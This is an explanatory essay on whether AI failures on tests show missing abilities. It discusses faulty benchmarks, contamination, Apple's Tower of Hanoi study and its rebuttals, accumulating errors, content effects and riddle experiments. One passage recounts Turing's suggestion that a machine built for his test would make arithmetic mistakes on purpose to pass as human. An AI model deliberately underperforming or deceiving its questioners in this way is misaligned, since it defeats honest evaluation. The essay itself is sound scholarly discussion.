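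Sometimes a system fails a test because it lacks a tool. In one kind of analogy puzzle, ABC changes to ABE and the solver must change MNO in the same way. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places along the alphabet. In 2023 Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy, including this one. When the models did worse on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting places in the shuffled alphabet, which models could not do reliably without a tool such as a code interpreter.

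Which side is right depends partly on how one defines the ability. If it is spotting the rule "move the last letter two places", counting is only an obstacle. But if it is applying a familiar rule in an unfamiliar setting, keeping track of the new order is arguably part of it. Asking the models to state the rule as well as the answer would help. If a model stated the right rule but gave the wrong letter, that would support Webb and colleagues.

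A model may also fail because it has too little computation for the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing many times before it answers. In one question, someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needs larger jars because something is too big, and the model had to identify what that was. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions, but switched to the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. The dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments also involved how much room models had to write out their answers.

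Even a network that has learned a general method may not use it consistently. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. They examined the networks' internal workings and found that a general method had formed while memorised answers were still interfering with it. The networks scored better on new sums once further training had removed the memorised answers. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought the general method formed later than it did.

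One failed attempt can wrongly suggest that an AI agent is unable to solve a problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 unpublished physics research problems, once with web access and once without. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with the web and 46 without it. Without the web, it wrongly rejected two problems as impossible, but it solved both with web access. Claude Opus 5.5 solved another problem without the web, but with web access it kept reaching its output limit and gave no valid answer. Each agent made only one attempt under each condition, so chance may explain some of these differences.

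### Faulty tests

Tests sometimes mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a description of a real software problem that programmers have already fixed, along with the code as it was before the fix. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and keeping 500 good ones.

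This careful selection still left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, as follows:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
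| Tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but chose another name would have failed. In another, the original programmers had fixed three faults. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three.

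The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had difficulty solving. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full benchmark of 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for much of the remaining 19.1%. But the engineers found no serious flaw in the other 56 difficult problems, and o3's trouble with those is still evidence of a weakness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the tests for its models' failures, but the same audit also gives reasons to distrust the models' successes.

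OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are also broken. Some of its tests are too strict, and others are so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. A faulty test can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

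The experts who write the answers also make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they rechecked them with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. The corrected solutions all agreed with the model's answers. With web access, Astra failed only one problem, which no other agent solved either. The problem required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and its intended solution depended partly on stretching the terms of the question.

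Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 4% of the questions. If a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, very few of its recorded failures come from errors in the key. If the model gets only 2% wrong, about two thirds of its recorded failures come from those errors.

### Misleading successes

Contamination is the best-known reason to distrust a success. Public benchmarks easily end up in training data, and a model may then do well by reproducing memorized answers. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems it had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, though the problem description did not explicitly require it. The setting appeared in the model's chain of thought, along with the approximate software version that introduced it.

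OpenAI then had GPT-5 question several models about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and solution when given only the problem's identification code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. All the models that OpenAI tested had memorized at least some of the problems or solutions. The faulty problems helped reveal this, because a model that gives an answer nobody could work out from the question has probably seen that answer before.

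*Why machines will still not rule the world* uses this audit to argue that high scores are poor evidence of general ability. It also describes an experiment where researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and some commercial models correctly guessed it, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances, so critics and developers can rarely prove it or rule it out.

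According to the same paper, leading models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper attributes some of the gap to the Pro tasks being longer and harder. OpenAI reports that the best score on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the low score did not show a lasting limit. But the high score is not fully trustworthy, because if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed some of the broken ones.

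Contamination weakens the evidence that a model has an ability, but does not show that the model lacks it. A student who saw the exam paper in advance may still know the subject. Only fresh questions can show whether the ability is there, so Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems. They found that the agents did almost as well without the web, even though many problems needed formulas from the research literature, and concluded that the models had memorised much of that literature. Remembering formulas is not cheating, since physicists do it too, and the agents still had to adapt the formulas to the problems. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve the problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that some answers had leaked.

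A system can also pass a test by using a shortcut, a rule that works on the test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, networks that classify photographs can do well by recognising textures. When shown a cat with the skin of an elephant, many label it an elephant, which suggests that their earlier successes had depended little on shape. But the networks could learn to classify by shape when researchers trained them on images in which texture gave no clue.

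Wrong answers can show that language models, too, take shortcuts. One of the physics problems resembled a published calculation for five dimensions but was set in four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, two of the weaker agents, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. This suggests they had matched the problem to a familiar paper without checking whether its formulas applied.

### Failures that survive a fair test

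Firestone recommends giving people and machines similar limits, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, researchers altered photographs to fool image-recognition networks. People often can't see such alterations, but the human eye blurs fine detail that the networks receive. When the researchers added a simulated retina to the networks, the alterations that still fooled them also fooled people who saw the pictures briefly.

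People can also be tested under a machine's limits. A network that has to choose from a fixed list of labels may call a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle," which seems absurd. When people had to choose from the same list, they agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

Another experiment tested how small a piece of a photograph can be before viewers stop recognising what it shows. People's accuracy collapsed below a certain size, while networks' accuracy fell gradually. The difference looked fundamental until other researchers noticed that the pieces had been chosen to suit people. When they used pieces chosen to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed in the same way.

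Some failures remain after such corrections. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. The networks learned to tell whether shapes touched or whether one enclosed another, but on sameness they did little or no better than chance. In one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone could find no unfairness that would explain this, since the images were simple, the only possible answers were "same" and "different", and even ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. He concluded that these networks differed deeply from people.

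That conclusion was reasonable for the nine networks, but Kim, Ricci and Serre went further and suggested that feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output, have a "fundamental inability" to learn such relations efficiently and reliably. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that, contrary to earlier suggestions, feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks. So even a failure on a fair test may show only that particular networks did not learn something from their training.

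A failure is good evidence that the tested system lacks an ability if it passes these checks:

1. The question is clear, the answer key is right, and the scoring accepts every correct answer.
2. The system receives the necessary information in a form that it can use.
3. The system has had instructions and practice comparable to those of the people it is compared with.
4. The failure persists over repeated attempts, and when someone rewords the question.
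5. It also persists when the system has enough room to reason and the tools that the task would normally allow. A claim about what a model can do without tools should say so.
6. The critic defined the ability before the test, and the task requires little else.

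## The dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments

In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, an experiment that soon became a famous case of the argument from failure. They gave language models four puzzles and made each one harder step by step until the models' accuracy fell to zero. Critics of language models took this as proof that the models cannot reason, and defenders replied that the test was flawed (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025), though both sides turned out to be partly right.

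### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Apple's researchers chose puzzles partly to avoid contamination. Models had scored lower on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although people had scored higher on the 2025 one, so the older questions may have been in the models' training data. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty while keeping the rules the same.

In the Tower of Hanoi, n discs of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

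M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Eight discs therefore need 255 moves and 15 discs need 32,767. The method is the same for any number of discs, so a bigger tower takes longer but requires no new idea.

In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends on a row with one empty square, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

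Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, with plain versions of the same models. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models could not run code, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator replayed the moves, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

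### The collapse

The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both kinds scored zero.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles but collapsed at nine. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve, and Claude made its first mistake as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

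The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, but near the collapse the chains became shorter again, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. This effect was strongest in o3-mini.

In another test, the researchers put a solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take much less work than inventing one. But accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

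The Hanoi result suggests a narrower conclusion, that the models probably had difficulty carrying out a long series of steps without a mistake. If they had failed because they didn't know how to solve the puzzle, giving them the procedure should have helped, but it didn't. The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the procedure there was a backtracking search, which tries moves and undoes those that don't lead to a solution. Working through such a search by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself.

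### Marcus's "knockout blow"

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students solve it routinely. He argued that if a billion-dollar system can't, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence are "truly remote". Marcus has long criticised neural networks for failing outside their training data, and he saw the result as confirming this criticism.

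Marcus also admitted a weakness in the argument, that many people make mistakes with eight discs too. He replied that people invented computers precisely to do large, tedious calculations reliably. In his view, artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptiveness with a computer's reliability, so the fact that people make these mistakes does not excuse a machine for making them. He added that people often fail because they lack memory, whereas language models have gigabytes of it.

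This reply changes the standard from human intelligence to more than human reliability. That is a reasonable demand for a machine that will run important infrastructure, but a machine that falls short of it may still match human intelligence, which is the possibility the argument from failure is meant to rule out. If people may use a computer for the tedious part, a fair comparison would let the model use one too. Marcus accepted that language models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing code, but he called even this unreliable, a claim researchers can test.

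Iman Mirzadeh, a lead author on the Apple paper, told Marcus that the models' written thoughts did not look logical, and that even giving them the procedure had not helped. He said the team was not arguing that having limits means models lack intelligence.

### Three objections

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and blamed the models' failures on the design of the experiment. The paper credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

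One objection was that the models ran out of room. At about 10 tokens per move, a full answer needs roughly the following number of tokens:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, no model could write out the solution for 13 discs or more, so failures at those sizes are not evidence about reasoning. Apple's revised paper leaves those sizes out. But the models' accuracy collapsed at eight or nine discs, where the solution is far shorter than the limit, as Lawsen acknowledged in a corrected version. Lawsen then argued that the models chose to stop early, and cited one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some of the shorter answers, but not the illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50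 of 255 with eight discs.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted every failure at those sizes against the models. The revised paper drops these cases. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists, so the mistake inflated the number of failures but did not cause the collapse.

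The third objection was that the test measured whether models could write out a long list of moves, rather than whether they could work out the solution. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed Apple's test with far fewer discs. Lawsen gave no exact figures and acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. The result is also weaker because a model could have memorised one of the many Tower of Hanoi programs on the web.

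Shojaee and colleagues answered that letting the models use tools would defeat the purpose. A teacher who sets an integral already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method, which an answer from software would not show. The comparison is fair, but it also counts against them, because a teacher who found a slip in the fortieth line of a long calculation would not conclude that the student cannot integrate.

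### What remained after the corrections

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and removed the faults. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight discs, so the length of a single answer was not the main problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs and often moving back and forth endlessly.

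When the River Crossing tests included only puzzles that have a solution, the supposed weakness largely disappeared. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The method is simple, since two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and the group repeats this until everyone is over. But it still takes 197 crossings without a mistake, not many fewer than the 255 moves of the eight-disc tower. The hardest case was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work. So the length of the solution does not by itself determine when a model fails.

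A small risk of error on each move can add up to what looks like a sudden loss of ability. If a model makes each move correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate with eight discs corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy gives a 43% chance of solving seven discs, 3% for nine and 0.1% for ten. In 25 attempts at nine discs, such a model would succeed less than once on average, with no drop in its accuracy per move.

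Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that models fail because they normally pick each token partly at random. The researchers switched this randomness off in DeepSeek-R1, and its performance still collapsed. But a model that always picks the most probable token will still make a mistake whenever that token is wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the idea of accumulating errors more directly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a simple rule for choosing each move and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disc puzzle. They also shuffled the discs' labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, much as in Apple's study. The researchers found that treating errors as independent fitted their data badly, and proposed a formula in which small errors in the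 network build up until they cross a threshold. It has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, the predicted accuracy is

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

With an invented noise rate of r = 0.0001, the same model's accuracy would fall from 98% for 50 moves to 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400.

The formula fitted most of the results on eight tasks, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit does not prove that the proposed mechanism is right, and the formula does not explain some of Apple's observations, such as why the chains of thought shrank or why Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 discs than with 10. But it does show that a collapse in accuracy is not enough to conclude that a model's reasoning has collapsed.

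If errors accumulate, correcting each one as it occurs should prevent the collapse. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 discs, which need 1,048,575 moves. Their system used a separate request for every move, threw out answers with suspicious formatting, and asked repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

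1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If a model is right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes gives it about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives it a 99% chance. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small, non-reasoning models. The researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result is not evidence that the models could have organised the work themselves. It does show that at least some systems that rely on a language model can finish a long puzzle.

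### Results from 2026

Voting works less well when a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, found such mistakes in Checker Jumping. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. They usually went wrong in copying out the board. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop a red checker from a long row, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Different models had trouble with largely different moves, which suggests that the errors came from the particular models and not from the puzzle.

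Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to have the model look eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and to combine predictions that started from different positions. With this method and a written strategy, but no tools, GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour in all 50 runs. With 17 of each colour, which takes 323 moves, it solved 80%. In Apple's study, models' accuracy had already collapsed with four of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Part of the improvement comes from the newer model and part from the method. When the researchers stopped combining predictions from different positions, GPT-5.2's success rate with 15 of each colour fell from 100% to 60%.

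Other research confirms that the weakness persists when models work alone. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that success dropped suddenly on most of its tasks, and that models often stated the rules correctly and then broke them. It cautions against concluding that the models "stop reasoning".

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) provides the clearest test of newer models. The model must reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, it sees the terms found so far and 32 rows of data. It must cancel out the effect of the known terms and work out which three of twelve variables form the next one, from 220 possible answers. The formulas are random, so a model is very unlikely to have seen them in training.

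| Known terms | Model | Correct without tools | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 15 | Sol 5.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 127 | Sol 5.6 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 |
| 255 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | Sol 5.6 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 |

Four more of Sol's attempts with code ended in server errors, but the difference is very large even if those count as failures. The result supports both Apple's defenders and its critics, because two leading models of 2026 still collapsed when they worked alone, but the collapse almost disappeared when they could run programs. It also answers the worry that Lawsen's models had merely recalled a famous program. In another experiment, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models keep a program that had just worked but stopped them from running it. The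 models then predicted the next term about as accurately as if they had guessed, so they had benefited from running the code, not merely from having written it.

### Which steps the experiment supports

The argument from failure starts from the claim that current systems fail at some task. Apple's study supports this claim well if the task is described accurately as writing out long solutions without tools and without a mistake, which the models it tested could not do. The support comes from the study's other results, not from its findings about impossible River Crossing puzzles and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with very many disks.

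The study only partly supports the claim that the models lacked an ability. They could not reliably carry out a long procedure on their own, even without a limit on answer length. This weakness matters to anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised. But the study does not show that the models were unable to reason or to understand the puzzle. Giving them the procedure made no difference, their errors began well into solutions that had been correct until then, and checking each move was enough for a model to complete a million moves.

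Apple tested only a handful of models, so its results could not establish a limit on all language models. Later results make a narrower version of that claim more plausible, because every model in these studies became unreliable on long enough tasks when it worked alone. The task length at which this happened varied widely with the model and the puzzle. Whether this unreliability counts as a limit of the design depends on whether the design includes a code interpreter or a system that checks each step.

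The experiment provides no evidence about what every possible machine can do. Marcus did not claim otherwise, and wrote that other forms of deep learning may eventually succeed. He compared the models with a conventional computer program, which is also a machine and solves the Tower of Hanoi easily.

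## Machine errors compared with human errors

People also make mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi, as Marcus admitted, so making mistakes does not by itself distinguish machines from people. Many critics therefore point to the kind of mistake, arguing that machines go wrong where no sensible person would and that this shows machine intelligence differs in kind from human intelligence.

### When machines were too accurate

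Critics now fault machines for making mistakes, but in 1950 Turing listed "make mistakes" among the things people said a machine would never do. In his test, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The objection was that the questioner could identify the machine by setting a few sums, because it would get them all right.

Turing replied that a machine built for the test would make mistakes on purpose. One of the sample answers in his paper is wrong, though he does not point this out. The questioner asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the answer, given after about 30 seconds, is 105,621, which is 100 too low.

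Turing also thought that the objection confused two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design. Philosophers usually discuss ideal machines, which have no faults by definition and so can never make this kind of mistake. An error of conclusion is a false statement, which is possible only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output, for instance by reading it as English. A machine with no faults could still type "0 = 1" repeatedly. It could also draw general conclusions from examples, and any method for doing that will sometimes give false results.

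Language models learn from examples, and their best-known mistakes are errors of conclusion. When a model cites a book that does not exist, the computer has normally done its arithmetic correctly. A machine can therefore give a false answer without being faulty, just as a person can reach a false conclusion without having a brain injury.

### Mistakes that people and models share

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. For example, if all students read, and some people who read write essays, it doesn't follow that any students write essays. Many people accept this argument anyway because they believe the conclusion. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. Psychologists call this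 influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a problem's content affected the reasoning of five language models, including versions of Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote new problems, in case the models had memorised existing ones, and gave the same problems to people. People and models did well on an easy task, completing sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", whatever the content. When judging whether arguments were valid, people and all the models did better if valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Models also tended to get the same arguments wrong as people did, even after the researchers accounted for this effect.

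The third task was a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver has to pick the cards that must be turned over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

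Lampinen and colleagues had everyone pick exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally outperformed people. People tended to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule, while models more often chose a card not mentioned in it, like the F. This difference in errors is uncertain, because it partly depended on how the researchers scored the models' answers.

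Those models are now old, but the bias persists in newer ones. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on arguments about familiar categories. For example, if all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, it follows that some dogs are cats, although no dog is. One of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, gave these shares of correct answers:

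| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |

To measure the content effect, the researchers averaged two differences in accuracy:

CE = ½[(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))].

A score of 0 means that belief makes no difference, and 1 means that it completely determines the answer. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it answered at once and 0.096 with a chain of thought. For the newer Qwen3-14B, the score fell from 0.213 to 0.014. *DERELAB* (2026) reports a similar pattern for confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite contrary evidence. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, but extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

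Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They compared the numbers a network computes when it classifies an argument as valid with those it computes when it classifies one as invalid, and did the same for true and false statements. The two differences were similar, and adding the true-false difference to the network's numbers could change whether it classified an argument as valid. Models in which the two differences were more similar also had larger content effects. This explains how truth comes to affect a model's classification of validity, but nobody knows whether the same thing happens in the human brain.

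Models might have picked up the bias towards believable conclusions by copying human reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest that people and models may both have learned it because it usually helps. Most of what people encounter, and most of what models read, is believable, so favouring believable conclusions is a good habit outside logic tests.

People also remember things that never happened. When psychologists show them a list of words such as "rest", "doze", "slumber" and "bed", many are later sure that it included "sleep", which it did not. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to language models stating plausible falsehoods, since in both cases a strong association seems to produce a false detail. Direct tests of models have given mixed results. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar false memories in several leading models. *Strong Memory,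 Weak Control* (2025) finds that larger models resist the effect, although people wrongly recognise the missing word 70% of the time. The word-list test may be a poor way to check the comparison, because a model can still consult the list in its input while it answers, whereas a model that invents a citation is relying on what it absorbed in training.

In the Moses illusion, people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" and answer "two". They know it was Noah, but the question sounds so familiar that they don't check the name. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer.

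None of this leads anyone to deny that people can reason. In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Many then judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, and it breaks a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

People who get the Linda problem wrong still know that winning two lotteries is less likely than winning one. Psychologists concluded that people sometimes replace a hard question with an easier one, such as which description suits Linda better. They did not conclude that people lack the ability to judge such probabilities, because people succeed on other problems that require it and there is a good explanation for the failure. Defending a machine in the same way requires both success on other problems and an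 explanation for the failure. Both exist for logical arguments, since Qwen3-14B judged 96.7% of them correctly with a chain of thought and researchers can trace the bias inside the network.

### The surgeon and the cowboy

In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The intended answer, which people miss if they assume that surgeons are men, is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models reliably give that answer. But Grzankowski and colleagues report that models have also given it in versions where the mother had died, or where the surgeon was emphatically described as a man. One commentator took this as a sign that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation".

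Few people would make that mistake, but Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to the Moses illusion because in both cases a familiar question triggers a familiar answer before the details have any effect.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested for this kind of mistake with 30 riddles from the internet and 30 altered versions that no longer contained a trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is just three days after Friday. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 adults answered six questions each.

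| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The overall scores are almost equal, but someone who saw only the altered riddles would think much less of the models than someone who saw only the genuine ones. The models did choose the wrong approach more often than people did. They looked for a trick that wasn't there in about 45% of the altered riddles, while people took about 29% of the genuine ones too literally.

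Memorisation explains much of the models' pattern of successes and errors. Given the first 40% of each riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was both to solve the original and to fail the altered version.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers left out answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had memorised many of them. Teaching people the original riddles before testing them on the altered ones would be more informative, since the Moses illusion also depends on knowing the story. The models also did not use extended reasoning, which greatly reduces content effects. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, but the size of the drop varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% overall, while Claude Opus 4.6 had one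 of the largest.

Claude Opus 4.6 had chosen the right answer every time in Wunderlich's car wash test, where answering out of habit also leads to a mistake. Such unevenness is typical of the leading systems of 2026, which can solve research problems in physics but fail at long logic puzzles unless they can run code.

### Does it matter if the errors are strange?

In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that a person's skill at one task is usually a good guide to their skill at similar tasks, but that this does not hold for AI. Someone who can solve advanced mathematics problems can also do primary-school sums, but a model that solves such problems may fail at the sums, or fail when a question is reworded in a way that makes no difference to a person. In one experiment, researchers took a simple problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant remark that five of them were rather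 small. Changes of this kind made several models do much worse.

An exam designed for people tests a small sample of what they need to know, and assumes that those who know the sample also know the rest. It also assumes that candidates haven't memorised large amounts of text from the internet. A model's score on the same exam may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do at work. Errors that people rarely make are also harder to guard against, because supervisors tend to check where people usually go wrong.

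Mitchell also concludes that whatever models of the world these systems contain are "not like ours". Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that researchers should study with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals. The strange errors support her conclusion well. But a mind unlike ours could still be capable, so her argument is stronger as a warning about trusting these systems than as evidence of an inherent limit.

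Turing recognized early on that a test of human likeness could be unfair to machines. A person who tried to pass as a machine would fail at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was very different from what people do. Turing called this a very strong objection, but set it aside because it wouldn't matter if a machine could pass the test anyway. The objection is still a good reason not to treat failing such a test as proof that a machine can't think.

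Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that a model can add even if its method is unfamiliar. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) extend this point to intelligence as a whole. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that any single scale for comparing people, dolphins and computers would be arbitrary. AI differs from people in structure and history, so one should expect it to be far better at some tasks and to fail at others that people find easy.

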